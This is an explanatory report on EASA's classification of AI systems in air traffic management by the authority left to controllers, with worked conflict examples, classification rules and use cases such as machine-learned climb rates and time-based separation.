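# EASA's AI levels in air traffic management: controller authority, explanation and the match with SESAR's levels of automation

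## What EASA's AI levels are and where they came from

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI-based systems by how much authority they take over from the people who work with them. The scheme has three levels, each with two sub-levels, ranging from Level 1A, where a system only improves the information a person sees, to Level 3B, where a system decides and acts with no person involved. EASA wrote it for all of aviation, including air traffic control ground systems, cockpits and maintenance hangars.

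### Controllers, providers and regulators

A licensed air traffic controller tells pilots what they may do and keeps aircraft a set minimum distance apart, called separation. For aircraft cruising under radar control, the minimum is commonly five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and the controller has to maintain one or the other. Controllers do this mainly by issuing clearances, which authorise an aircraft to proceed under stated conditions, such as to climb to a given altitude, turn onto a heading, take off or land. When two aircraft are on course to pass closer than the minimum, controllers call this a conflict. Much of the job is seeing conflicts early and choosing which aircraft to turn, climb or slow down.

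Controllers usually work for an air navigation service provider, the organisation that staffs a country's towers and control centres and runs their radar, radio and software. This ground side of aviation is called air traffic management and air navigation services (ATM/ANS). According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), AI-enabled assistants were already supporting controllers in operation, for example by better predicting where each aircraft will be and when, which helps staff spot overloaded airspace early.

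EASA is the European Union's aviation safety regulator. It drafts the rules that the European Commission turns into law, publishes guidance on how to meet them, and certifies aircraft and equipment. SESAR is a modernisation programme. The SESAR Joint Undertaking describes it as the technological pillar of the Single European Sky, a 2004 initiative to make European air traffic management safer, cheaper and cleaner. SESAR has its own scale, the levels of automation, which only partly matches EASA's AI levels.

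### The three levels

EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions and take actions without another participant's approval. The levels reflect how much authority passes from the end user, the person who works with the system in operation, to the system. In air traffic control, the end user is normally the controller.

EASA defines the levels in its Concept Paper, last completed as Issue 2 in March 2024. At Level 1, the end user takes every decision and carries out every action. A Level 1A system augments what the person perceives or knows, and a Level 1B system helps the person choose a decision or an action. At Level 2, human-AI teaming, the system can select and carry out actions automatically, while the end user keeps full oversight and can override it at any time. In cooperation (2A), the system works towards the end user's own goal, and in collaboration (2B), the system and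 the end user pursue a shared goal. Level 3, advanced automation, gives the system full authority. A human still safeguards a Level 3A system from a distance, while Level 3B involves no end user.

If two airliners were converging at the same altitude, a Level 1A tool might display where each will be in eight minutes. A Level 1B tool might propose turning the second aircraft ten degrees to the right, and the controller would decide whether to do so and issue any clearance by voice. At Level 2, the system could transmit that clearance itself while the controller watched and could override it. A Level 3A system would routinely resolve such conflicts and call on a human only when something went wrong.

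EASA based the three levels on what manufacturers and other companies expected to deploy, and in what order. They expected assisting functions first, then teaming, then more autonomy for the machine. In Issue 1 of the Concept Paper, EASA added that the levels classify how people use AI-based systems and are not an automation scheme. A level therefore depends little on how sophisticated the software is, and a very large neural network that only draws a better predicted flight path is still Level 1A.

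### Why a trained model does not fit the usual assurance

Most of EASA's guidance concerns machine learning, in which an algorithm fits a program's rules to data instead of developers writing them out. One of the two air traffic applications that EASA works through in the Concept Paper predicts how fast an aircraft will climb or descend. A model for this task can be written as a function f(x; θ), where x stands for the inputs, which might be aircraft type, altitude and temperature, and θ for the numerical parameters, of which there can be millions. For each recorded flight i, a cost function L measures the gap between the prediction f(xᵢ; θ) and the rate yᵢ that the aircraft achieved. Training adjusts θ step by step until the average of L over the recorded flights is small. Developers can then freeze θ, so that in operation the system only computes outputs from new inputs.

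That is supervised learning, where every example is labelled with the right answer. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in unlabelled data. In reinforcement learning, a program practises in a simulated or real environment, and its parameters change according to the rewards and penalties it receives for the effects of its actions. In Roadmap 2.0, EASA reported that SESAR projects, companies and service providers were investigating reinforcement learning for detecting and resolving air traffic conflicts.

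Approval of conventional aviation software depends on a chain of written evidence. Engineers state what the system must do, break this down into smaller requirements, write code for each, and test the code against its requirement. A reviewer can then trace any line of code back to the reason it exists. EASA calls this process development assurance. It is planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation.

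A trained model breaks this chain in the middle. Engineers can still state the requirement at the top, for instance that the predicted climb rate must lie within so many feet per minute of the true one. They can also check the code at the bottom in the usual way, since it mostly multiplies and adds. But the behaviour that matters for safety depends on the values of θ, and nobody can trace any one of those millions of numbers to a requirement. The values come from the data, so if the data are incomplete or wrong, the model can be wrong even when every line of code is correct. EASA therefore keeps the requirements-based approach for the system as a whole but changes it for the layers that rely on learning, where it treats data management as a proxy for tracing requirements.

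A model with fixed parameters always gives the same output for the same input, but engineers cannot easily predict its output for a new input. EASA therefore prefers to speak of unpredictability rather than a lack of determinism. Small changes in the input, some too small for a person to notice, can also shift the output.

EASA addresses this through learning assurance, the planned work that shows a trained model meets its requirements and works on data it has not seen. Much of it concerns the data sets, which must be correct, complete and representative of the system's operating conditions, which the developers must define beforehand. The developers must then show that the model generalises, meaning that it performs well enough on new operational data, and that it is robust, meaning that it keeps its performance under all foreseeable conditions. A climb-rate model trained only on summer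 flights may score very well on other summer flights and badly in January, when cold air changes how engines and wings perform. Test data kept out of training can expose this failure only if they include winter flights.

EASA considers models that keep learning in service incompatible with current certification processes, and it limited Issue 1 to models that developers freeze before approval. In Issue 2, EASA concedes that current technology may not yet be able to meet some of its objectives.

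### The four parts of the trustworthiness framework

Learning assurance is one piece of a larger framework, which EASA divides into four "building blocks".

- **Trustworthiness analysis** describes the application and its level, and assesses its safety, its information security and its ethics.
- **AI assurance** covers the evidence about the system itself: learning assurance, explanations detailed enough for engineers, authorities and accident investigators, and the recording of data in operation.
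- **Human factors for AI** deals with the person at the controls, including the explanations an end user receives during the work and the way human and system divide tasks.
- **AI safety risk mitigation** addresses the risk that remains when developers cannot open the "black box" far enough to meet all the objectives of the assurance and human factors blocks.

Every applicant has to carry out the full trustworthiness analysis, which includes determining the application's AI level. The depth of the other three blocks depends on that level and on how critical the application is to safety.

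### From Roadmap 1.0 to Proposed Issue 3

EASA's AI levels came from the work of an internal task force on AI that the agency set up in October 2018. EASA published the result, Roadmap 1.0, on 7 February 2020 (EASA, 2020). The roadmap contained the three general levels and the four building blocks, and it focused on machine learning, especially deep neural networks.

The Concept Paper then began to provide guidance for the levels, starting with Level 1. Issue 1 covered only that level and only supervised learning. A draft was open to industry comment by the spring of 2021 (Aviation Today, 2021), and the final text followed in December. Issue 1 already divided Levels 1 and 3 into A and B, but it kept Level 2 as a single class named "human/machine collaboration" and noted that it needed no further subcategories.

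EASA revised that judgement a little over a year later. While working out the human factors guidance for Level 2, it found that it needed to distinguish cooperation from collaboration. EASA (2023) released a proposed Issue 2 for consultation on 24 February, and Roadmap 2.0, published in May, adopted that draft's split of Level 2 into 2A and 2B. The new Roadmap also widened version 1.0's definition of AI, which had been technology that appears to emulate human performance. It used wording from the European Commission's proposal for an AI Act, which brought in logic- and knowledge-based systems, statistical methods and hybrids of these.

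Roadmap 2.0 also forecast the first Level 1 approvals for 2025 and Level 2 for around 2035, with "virtual co-controllers" for conflict detection and resolution as the air traffic example. Level 3 would arrive gradually between 2035 and 2050. EASA called the Level 2 date a prediction from the major aviation stakeholders and not a formal target.

EASA published the final version of Issue 2 in March 2024. It added full guidance for Level 2 and a first set of objectives for unsupervised learning. It also renamed two of the building blocks to reflect their wider scope, changing "learning assurance" to "AI assurance" and "AI explainability" to "human factors for AI". Issue 2 uses "safeguard" to describe the human's role in a Level 3A system, where Issue 1 and Roadmap 2.0 used "override", so the older documents are an unreliable guide to how EASA now defines that level.

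Proposed Issue 3 came out on 3 June 2026, the year after the Roadmap had planned to consult on guidance for Level 3. It extends the guidance to Level 3, to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge. In its announcement, EASA (2026) described it as the last Concept Paper planned under Roadmap 2.0 and invited comments until 12 August. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) also listed a Level 0, for systems that gather and analyse information with no direct contact with an end user and no link to a decision. EASA attributed all four levels to the Roadmap, but Roadmap 2.0 as published has only three. Level 0 comes from Proposed Issue 3, whose opening chapters are summarised in a blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). According to the same post, the draft also renames the human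 factors block "human-centred design".

On 5 December 2026, EASA's download page, *More information on the concept paper consultation*, still offered Issue 3 only as a proposal. Level 0 and the detailed Level 3 guidance are therefore still in draft, and Issue 2 remains the reference for Levels 1 and 2.

None of these texts is law. In the foreword to Issue 2, EASA states that the paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance" and warns that following the guidelines does not guarantee approval. The texts still matter because EASA can apply their objectives to individual projects while no formal rules exist. By 2023 it had done so through special conditions, which are requirements for features that existing certification rules do not cover. The first special condition for machine learning dates from April 2022. EASA is developing binding rules through a separate rulemaking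 task, RMT.0742, which produced its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA's responses were still outstanding in September.

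## How a system is given its level

The applicant, meaning the manufacturer or service provider that seeks approval, proposes a system's level and has to justify it. In Issue 2 of the Concept Paper, EASA asks the applicant to first list the end users, with their roles, responsibilities and expected training, and name the high-level tasks that each performs with the system. A high-level task is the broadest task on which the person and the system interact. For example, two controllers often share a block of en-route airspace, one planning ahead and the other talking to the pilots. If they use a conflict tool, the planning controller's high-level task might be finding conflicts, and the other controller's might be resolving them.

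The applicant then writes a concept of operations, which describes how and under which conditions people will use the system, and who does which part of each task. A functional analysis breaks the system into smaller functions and shows which depend on machine learning. After both steps, the applicant turns to the table of levels, which combines the function that the system performs with the authority that the end user keeps.

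### The four functions

EASA took the functions from a paper by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They started from a simple account of how people process information, in four stages, and argued that a machine can take over the equivalent of each stage:

- Information acquisition means sensing and registering data, such as the position of each aircraft on radar.
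- Information analysis means drawing inferences from the data, such as where two aircraft will be in eight minutes.
- Decision-making means selecting among alternatives, such as turning one aircraft or climbing the other.
- Action implementation means carrying out the choice, for instance by sending the clearance to the pilot.

Sheridan had earlier worked with William Verplank on a ten-level scale for controlling undersea machines remotely. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) names this scale as the origin of graded automation. The 2000 model rates automation separately for each of the four functions, from low to high. A system can therefore be highly automated in analysis but leave all action to a person, as a radar display with conflict prediction does.

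A research project called HARVIS later added a distinction between supporting a person in a function and performing the function automatically. EASA kept that distinction and divided the automatic cases by how closely the end user oversees them.

### Authority and the four kinds of oversight

A system has authority only where it can decide without the end user's approval. Even a tool that gives perfect advice has no authority if a controller must accept the advice before anything happens. Authority is also separate from accountability. Up to and including Level 2, the end user remains accountable for the operation, even after handing over part of the authority.

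In Issue 2, EASA distinguishes four kinds of oversight by what the end user can still do:

- *Directed*: the end user actively monitors the system's tasks, can cross-check every decision and can intervene in every action. This leaves the end user with full authority.
- *Supervised*: the end user actively monitors the tasks and can intervene in every action, but the system takes some decisions and carries out some actions in relative independence. Both keep a shared awareness of the situation. The end user has partial authority.
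- *Safeguarded*: the end user oversees the operation and, after an alert, can override selected decisions and actions where safety or security requires it. The end user has limited authority, which can return to partial or full depending on events and on the concept of operations.
- *Non-supervised*: no end user takes part, so nobody can override the system.

Directed and supervised oversight are similar in that the end user can stop any action. Under directed oversight the end user can also check each decision, so none stands unless a person allows it, whereas under supervised oversight some decisions take effect without that check. Safeguarded oversight drops active monitoring, so the end user depends on the alert.

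### The table of levels

Functions and oversight together give the scheme that applicants use under Issue 2:

| AI level | What the system contributes to the high-level task | Authority of the end user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Support for information acquisition | Full |
| 1A, human augmentation | Support for information analysis | Full |
| 1B, human assistance | Support for decision-making | Full |
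| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Directed decision and automatic action | Full |
| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decision and action | Partial |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decision and action | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decision and action | Not applicable |

The end user has full authority at EASA's levels 1A, 1B and 2A, so only a tool's function distinguishes them. Level 1A covers functions from sorting information to predicting what comes next. A tool that suggests even a single radio frequency, which the user may accept or amend, is 1B, as is one that presents only some of the possible options.

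At Level 2A, the system starts to act. EASA's explanation shows that the brief table entry covers two arrangements. In one, the end user decides and the system carries out the course of action, as when an assistant configures an aircraft for its approach. In the other, the system also makes the decision, for instance to continue an automatic landing, while the pilot monitors it fully and can still break off the landing. At Level 2B, the system must also be able to take over some decision-making authority, share awareness of the situation and readjust the division of tasks in real time.

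The boundary between 2B and 3A depends on how far the end user can intervene. At Level 2 the end user must be able to intervene in every decision or action, but at 3A only where safety requires it. EASA's example of 3A is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. Issue 2 provisionally distinguishes 3A from 3B by whether there is an end user.

### Level 0

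Issue 2 has no obvious place for a model that has no contact with an end user and makes no decisions. Its levels up to 3A are for systems with an end user, and 3B is for systems that decide and act. Level 0 fills this gap. In its Asia-Pacific conference paper, EASA sets two conditions for Level 0: no direct contact with an end user and no link to a decision. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the distinction between Level 0 and Level 1 in Proposed Issue 3 depends only on whether the system has direct contact with an end user.

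These two accounts can lead to different levels. A trained model might predict climb rates and pass them to a conventional program, which then warns the controller of conflicts. If the applicant treats the model as a separate system, no controller is in contact with it, so it is Level 0 by the blog's test. But its predictions influence what controllers decide, so it fails EASA's second condition. If the applicant defines the system to include the warning display, the controller is in direct contact with it, so it cannot be Level 0. Level 1A is the safer assumption while the text is in draft.

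Proposed Issue 3, from June 2026, is the earliest text confirmed to contain Level 0. Coverage of NPA 2025-07, which EASA published seven months earlier, suggests that its scheme had no Level 0. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the NPA as preparation for Level 1 and Level 2 requirements. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article on the NPA, lists levels from 1A to 3B, but the head of training who supplied the list was describing the Roadmap. This coverage is not strong evidence. EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 3 did not mention Level 0 either, although that draft contains it, so the NPA may have introduced Level 0 first.

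### The rules for classifying

Issue 2 contains five rules for using the table. The first is to classify a system by its high-level task. A conflict tool takes many small automatic steps, such as discarding a faulty radar return or choosing between two position reports. Each step, viewed alone, is a decision that no controller supervises, so an applicant who classified it that way might arrive at 3B. EASA warns that dividing a system this finely can lead to over-classifying it. The tool supports information analysis in the high-level task of finding conflicts, which makes it 1A.

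Under the second rule, only systems that contain machine learning get a level. The applicant leaves out tasks that people perform alone and tasks that belong to other systems or subsystems without machine learning. A conventional program that automatically passes flight data between control centres has no AI level, even if it runs with little or no supervision.

Thirdly, a system takes the level of its highest-level function. If it advises on most conflicts (1B) but can resolve simple ones under supervision (2B), the whole system is 2B. EASA refers to the system's "full capability", so a provider would not clearly qualify for a lower level by leaving the 2B function switched off. The case for a lower level would be much clearer if the function were removed from the system.

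The fourth rule settles doubtful cases: the applicant should assume the higher level.

Finally, the level stays fixed in operation. A 2B system that falls back to giving advice after a fault is still 2B, whereas SESAR's levels of automation can change from one phase of work to the next. EASA needs a fixed level because the level helps determine which of the Concept Paper's objectives apply, and developers have to know that long before a controller first uses the system.

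In comments on NPA 2025-07 that Halldale published, EASA said that the proposal classifies systems by their level of authority and treats safety impact as an additional criterion. The level therefore does not show how dangerous a system is. A 1A display that shows aircraft in the wrong place could do more harm than a 2A function that sends routine frequency changes. The assurance level, which sets how rigorous the software work must be, accounts for that difference.

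### One conflict at every level

Two airliners are cruising at the same altitude, each at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. One is flying north and the other east, on tracks that cross. The northbound aircraft is 62.0 miles from the crossing point and the eastbound aircraft is 66.2 miles from it, so when the first reaches the crossing, the second is still 4.2 miles away. They are closest about 16 seconds later, when the northbound aircraft is 2.1 miles past the crossing and the eastbound aircraft is 2.1 miles short of it. They are then √(2.1² + 2.1²), or about 3.0 nautical miles, apart, and the rules require 5.

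That moment is eight minutes away, so there is time to act. If the eastbound aircraft turns right by five degrees now, it will pass about 7 miles behind the other. A ten-degree turn increases the distance to about 11 miles. The calculation is simple because both aircraft hold a constant speed and heading. When they climb or the wind changes, the prediction is harder, and a trained model may do it better than a simple formula. The prediction stays at 3 miles in what follows.

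At **Level 0**, the model computes the 3 miles and stores the result in a file. No controller sees the file during operations, and no tool that controllers rely on reads it.

At **Level 1A**, the tool highlights the two aircraft and shows the controller "3.0 NM in 8 min". The controller thinks of a solution and gives the instruction by radio. The tool may also rank this conflict above less urgent ones, since sorting information is still augmentation.

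**Level 1B.** The tool adds two options, a right turn of five or ten degrees. The controller picks one or does something else, such as ordering a descent, and again instructs the pilot by radio.

At **Level 2A**, the system sends the instruction by data link, which carries text messages between the ground and the cockpit. In one version, the controller chooses the ten-degree turn and the system carries out the plan by sending the turn and, later, the return to course. In the other, the system chooses the turn, and the controller can check the choice and stop it. The controller has full authority in both versions.

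At **Level 2B**, the system and the controller divide the traffic between them. The system might take simple crossings like this one while the controller deals with aircraft that are avoiding a thunderstorm, and they can change the division as the workload shifts. The system decides on the turn and sends it with relative independence. The controller monitors it and can intervene in any instruction, but does not check every decision.

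At Level 3A, the system routinely resolves conflicts, and no one is actively watching this pair of aircraft. If the eastbound aircraft fails to acknowledge the turn, a human receives an alert and can then override the system.

At Level 3B, the system chooses the turn and sends it without involving a controller. If the aircraft does not respond, the system has to find another solution itself.

From the second version of 2A up to 3B, the system both makes the decision and sends the message. The pilot might receive the same message at the same moment in all four cases. The cases differ in what the controller can see, check and stop, which depends on the display, the procedures and the workload as much as on the software. An applicant therefore cannot determine the level from the model alone.

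The time the controller has to intervene also matters. A concept of operations may state that the controller can check each decision, even though the system handles a dozen conflicts at once and sends each message two seconds after choosing it. EASA's definitions refer to the end user's ability to intervene but set no minimum time for doing so. Still, an ability that nobody could use in practice would hardly meet them. If the controller could not realistically stop each instruction, the system would fail the condition for Level 2 and belong in Level 3.

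### Hard cases

With the tool that offers two turns, the controller clicks on "ten degrees right" and the system transmits the instruction. EASA's Issue 2 gives grounds for assigning the tool either of two levels.

Three passages support classifying the tool as 2A. In its overview of the levels, EASA writes that the end user implements all actions at Level 1. It then explains that at 1B only the end user implements the chosen action, and that 2A expressly includes systems that carry out a course of action automatically after the end user has made the decision. But in a note among these explanations, EASA allows a Level 1 system to act automatically, depending on the concept of operations, and adds that such action is not relevant to the classification. Under this note, the tool could remain 1B.

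One way to reconcile the passages is to ask which part of the system acts. If a conventional data link transmits the message that the controller selected, the sending involves no machine learning, and the second rule excludes it from the classification. That leaves only the advice to classify, so the tool is 1B. If the trained part carries out the plan, for example by choosing when to send the turn back to course, the tool is 2A. This interpretation gives the note an effect without changing the definition of 2A, but EASA does not state it explicitly. An applicant who wants 1B would need to argue for it in the justification that EASA requires. Without a convincing argument, the rule on doubtful cases leads to 2A.

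In another design, the trained model only predicts the flight paths, and a conventional program picks the turn and transmits it while the controller supervises. The controller has given up as much authority as in the 2B version of the example. On a strict reading of the same rule about machine learning, however, the system is only level 1A, because only the prediction uses machine learning and therefore counts.

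EASA also tells applicants to consider the full capability of the AI-based system, which it describes as containing conventional subsystems as well as trained ones. This supports the wider reading over the strict one. The wider reading also fits the scheme's purpose better, since the levels are supposed to track authority, but the strict reading is closer to the plain wording. An applicant therefore has good reason to be in doubt, and so to choose the higher level. The conventional program is scrutinised under either reading, because air traffic service providers must assess the safety of changes to their whole functional system, which under Regulation (EU) 2017/373 includes procedures and people as well as equipment.

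The instruction to assume the higher level when in doubt is compatible with the warning against over-classifying, because they apply at different steps. The applicant first identifies the high-level task to classify and, to avoid over-classifying, ignores the small functions inside it. For example, a conflict tool should not be classified as 3B just because it discards faulty radar returns by itself. The applicant then decides the level of the task, assuming the higher level when in doubt. Uncertainty about whether the tool only informs the controller or also recommends a solution is therefore a reason to choose 1B over 1A.

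This works less well when a small function has large consequences. Many conflict tools give false alarms, and a developer might train a model to suppress the alerts it rates as false. The controller never sees those alerts and so cannot check whether the model was right. If the model wrongly suppresses the alert for the two airliners, the controller may notice the conflict with much less than eight minutes left before they meet, or not at all. The tool is still 1A under the rules, because its high-level task is finding conflicts and the controller takes every decision about the traffic. A higher level would misdescribe who controls the aircraft. The applicant has to address the hidden alerts in the safety assessment by showing how often the model suppresses alerts for real conflicts and what would catch the error.

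## Level 1 systems, which inform or advise the controller

EASA expects developers of systems that inform the controller (1A) to follow existing guidance on interface design. For systems that help the controller choose (1B) and those at higher levels, it also expects them to make the system explain its output to the end user.

### The boundary between 1A and 1B

In Issue 2, EASA draws the boundary at support for choosing among options. In practice, a system's classification depends on whether its output describes the traffic or an action the controller could take in response.

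One of EASA's examples of 1A is a conflict probe, a tool that predicts whether an instruction would cause a conflict. When the controller considers letting an aircraft climb, the probe uses AI to analyse the climb while the controller checks the altitudes in between. The tool only predicts the consequences of an instruction the controller thought of. A tool that tried every heading on its own and coloured the safe ones green would be harder to classify. Each colour is a prediction, but together the green headings form a list of options, so the rule on doubtful cases would make the tool 1B.

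A prediction can also be so specific that it leaves only one sensible action. Suppose other aircraft block the altitudes above and below the two converging airliners, and storms block every turn except a right turn by the eastbound one. A display that showed all of this would still be 1A by EASA's wording, because it presents no alternatives and the controller works out the turn.

EASA is less clear about a similar case from aircraft maintenance. A trained model predicts how much corrosion each part of an aircraft has and when someone should inspect it, which leaves the planning engineer little to work out. EASA's summary table lists this output as information analysis (1A). In the accompanying text, EASA first classifies the system as 1B because it supports the decision on when to inspect, but then allows that it may be only 1A because the engineer must also consider hangar space and whether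 the aircraft is available. That second argument is too broad, since almost every decision a controller takes also depends on factors the tool does not take into account, and most advice would therefore count only as information. An applicant whose tool makes predictions that amount to instructions would do better to assume 1B.

A tool that shows only some of the options is easier to classify. EASA places it in 1B, the same level as a tool that shows all of them. The controller can still order an option that the tool leaves out. But if the developers programmed the tool to drop every option that burns more fuel, they have made part of the selection before the controller sees anything.

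### Machine-learned climb and descent rates

EASA's first air traffic use case comes from EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that acts as Europe's Network Manager. It balances flights against the capacity of airspace and airports, and computes a "4D trajectory" for each flight, which is the aircraft's expected position in three dimensions over time. Position reports, changed flight plans and simulations trigger new calculations. EASA roughly estimates 300 million trajectories on a day with 30,000 flights.

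The existing software estimates climb and descent rates using aircraft performance tables. In the use case, a deep neural network makes this estimate instead, and the rest of the trajectory calculation is unchanged. The end users are en-route and tower controllers, airline dispatchers, local flow managers and the Network Manager's staff. They see a flight profile that should be more accurate, with no new symbols or messages.

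EUROCONTROL trained the network on flights from January 2018 to September 2020, which gave about 370 million samples after cleaning. The developers removed samples with implausibly high climb rates. EASA gives the cut-off as 1,000 feet per minute, probably a misprint, since airliners often climb faster than that and the cut removed only about 0.1% of the samples. The network has six hidden layers, which narrow from 512 neurons to 64. Its ten inputs include the aircraft type, the airline, the coordinates of both airports, the day of the year and the climb rate from the flight's planned profile. Training minimised the mean absolute error,

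(1/N) Σ |f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ|,

so an error of 400 feet per minute counts twice as much as one of 200. The developers had also prepared wind data, but none of the ten final inputs is a weather value. The day of the year can capture typical seasonal effects, though not an unusually warm day in January.

The developers set aside a random 5% of the data for testing. On this test set, the network's predictions were much closer to the actual climb rates than the older method's were. If the random draw split points from the same climb between the training and test data, the network would look more accurate than it would be on new flights.

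EUROCONTROL also replayed three days of traffic from 2020 and compared the old calculation with the new one across the network:

| Day replayed | Improvement in the average | Improvement in the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2020 | 5.54% | 10.71% |
| 10 August 2020 | 6.06% | 10.98% |
| 18 December 2020 | 4.60% | 8.48% |

The published figures have no unit but presumably measure prediction error. Only the December day comes after the training data ends, so it is the fairest test, and it shows the smallest gain. One day is not enough to tell whether the network generally performs worse on new traffic.

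EASA assigns the system to 1A because it only makes the climb and descent phases of predicted trajectories more precise and suggests no action. People or other machines make the decisions, many steps after the prediction. EASA's draft Level 0 would not obviously fit, because it requires that the AI have no link to decision-making, and flow managers use these trajectories to decide how to relieve congested airspace.

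The use case applies software assurance level (SWAL) 4, the least rigorous of the four levels for air traffic software. One of the safeguards EASA lists is that the surrounding software must check each prediction against set criteria and return to the older calculation if the prediction fails. This check matters because EUROCONTROL had not yet tested the network's robustness, for example how it handles an unknown airport or aircraft type.

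### Time-based separation with optimised runway delivery

In the second use case, the controller's screen shows a new aid. In a strong headwind, aircraft approach the runway more slowly over the ground. If controllers keep them a fixed distance apart, each aircraft takes longer to cover the gap, so fewer can land per hour. Much of the gap protects the following aircraft from wake turbulence, the swirling air behind the aircraft ahead, which weakens with time. Time-based separation therefore keeps the time between aircraft roughly constant and lets the distance shrink.

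For example, an aircraft with an airspeed of 140 knots covers 5 nautical miles in about 129 seconds in still air. Against a headwind of 30 knots, its ground speed is 110 knots, and the same distance takes about 164 seconds. To keep the time at 129 seconds, the controller could reduce the gap to 110/140 × 5, or about 3.9 nautical miles.

Controllers cannot do this calculation for every pair of aircraft, so a tool shows them the distance. The main end users are approach and tower controllers and their supervisors. Behind each leading aircraft, the radar display shows two chevrons:

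- The **final target distance** marks the minimum gap that must remain when the leader reaches the start of the runway.
- The **initial target distance** marks a larger gap to set up earlier. The leader slows down first, so the follower catches up, and the extra distance allows for that. This second chevron is the "optimised runway delivery" part.

EUROCONTROL's COAST service trains the models used to calculate these distances on an airport's own radar tracks, flight data and weather records. One model predicts how long the following aircraft will take to fly the last part of the approach. Four other models add buffers because actual flight times vary around the prediction. Three buffers concern wake turbulence, and the fourth allows for the time the leading aircraft needs to leave the runway.

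For wake turbulence, EUROCONTROL takes as its reference the times between aircraft when controllers apply the usual distance minimum in light wind. If aircraft fly exactly at the final target distance, at most 50% of pairs may fall below the reference median, at most 10% below its 10th percentile and at most 1% below its 1st percentile. Each condition produces a distance: d₅₀, d₁₀ and d₁. With D as the usual minimum for wake turbulence, the software computes

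wake distance = min(D, max(d₅₀, d₁₀, d₁)),

final target distance = max(radar minimum, wake distance, runway distance).

The three percentages are design targets, not results from an airport. For each runway, wind condition, aircraft type and airline, the developers compare the trained models' error rates with the targets, using data kept out of training. Where the data cannot show with enough confidence that the models meet the targets, the software uses a more cautious conventional model.

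EASA classifies the two chevrons differently. The final target distance is 1A because controllers always had to apply a minimum and now receive it from the system instead of a table. EASA also reasons that machine learning does not change how controllers work in this case. The initial target distance is 1B because it is new. Controllers are typically neither used to defining this spacing nor trained to do so, and EASA concludes that they must rely on the system for it. They may still choose a larger or smaller gap if they respect the final target distance. The whole system takes the higher level, 1B.

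EASA separates the two chevrons by whether the aid changes the controller's work, which differs from the general test of whether the system supports a choice among options. Both chevrons mark a distance that the controller should aim for, so both could count as decision support under the general wording. The summary table lists the trajectory prediction inside this tool as 1B, although it lists trajectory calculation in the first use case as 1A. An applicant therefore cannot copy a level from a function with a similar name and has to show what the controller does with the output.

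The expected level for this use case is SWAL 3, one step stricter than in the first case, subject to a safety assessment at each airport. The generic assessment covers wake encounters, runway collisions and mid-air collisions. The risk of each must be no greater than under the existing distance rules.

EASA reports in Issue 2 that certain airports had already deployed time-based separation, which confirms operational use of the concept but not of the trained models. EASA's clearest statement about machine learning in daily use is in Roadmap 2.0, which described better trajectory prediction as already in operation in 2023. Neither document confirms that European controllers were using a particular Level 1 machine-learning tool in 2025 or 2026.

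### SafeTeam's assistant for en-route controllers

A third case comes from SafeTeam, an EU-funded research project on how people and digital assistants can work safely together in aviation. Its *Human factors design principles for an en-route digital assistant* (2023) describes Victor5, an assistant made by the company DataBeacon. Victor5 runs on a cloud platform for machine-learning models and shows live traffic on a display much like a controller's own.

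Victor5 joins two aircraft with an orange line if it predicts they will pass within 9 nautical miles of each other. A label gives their current distance, their minimum distance and the time until they reach that minimum or lose separation, whichever comes first. For the two converging airliners, the label would read about 91 miles, 3.0 miles and 7.7 minutes. Victor5 also marks in green any aircraft it expects to cross the sector without interfering with others, and it can display a wind map.

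These functions only describe the traffic, so they are 1A by EASA's rules. SafeTeam also intends Victor5 to propose solutions to conflicts, which a human controller would have to approve. Proposing solutions supports a decision, and a system is classified by its highest function, so the full assistant is 1B. SafeTeam itself assesses Victor5 on a ten-level scale of automation, which does not convert directly into EASA's levels.

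The orange line shows how a display that only gives information can still influence a decision. Turning the eastbound airliner by five degrees would leave 7 miles between the aircraft, which is enough for separation, but the orange line would stay because the distance is less than 9 miles. Turning it by ten degrees would remove the line. A busy controller may well prefer the ten-degree turn because it clears the screen, although Victor5 never recommended it.

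SafeTeam wants to introduce the assistant first to planning controllers rather than executive controllers, who talk to the pilots. The planner would see its output on a separate screen that is not safety-critical, before any urgent action is necessary, and could pass on useful information. This would give people time to judge the output and keep the assistant away from the most critical position.

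SafeTeam tested version 1.0.0 with users and gave them questionnaires on its usability, interface and efficiency. Such questionnaires can reveal a confusing label or an unwanted function, but because they record opinions, they cannot measure how often a controller would follow a wrong prediction.

### When advice takes over the decision

A controller who must approve every action has full authority by EASA's definition. In practice, the system's advice can still determine the outcome in two ways.

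Lack of time is one reason a controller may approve a tool's advice without independently checking it. Suppose the controller needs 40 seconds to assess a conflict and find a solution, but the tool presents its advice 15 seconds before the last moment to act. The controller can then only accept the advice or reject it without an alternative, and almost anyone would accept.

The other is habit. If a tool is wrong with probability p and the controller catches a share c of its errors, wrong advice gets through with probability p(1 − c). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool is wrong once in 100 cases and an alert controller catches 95% of the errors, so five errors in 10,000 cases get through. A better tool is wrong only once in 1,000 cases, but after months without seeing an error the controller checks less and catches only 40%, so six errors in 10,000 cases get through. A more accurate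 tool therefore does not necessarily make the controller and the tool safer together.

In Issue 2, EASA expects that as AI systems become more reliable and more common, end users will rely on them without fully understanding their limits. It also expects "errors of commission", in which people accept a wrong output without evaluating it critically, to increase as systems move from 1B to 2A and from 2A to 2B. It warns that people may also forget to look up relevant information because they believe the AI is handling the matter.

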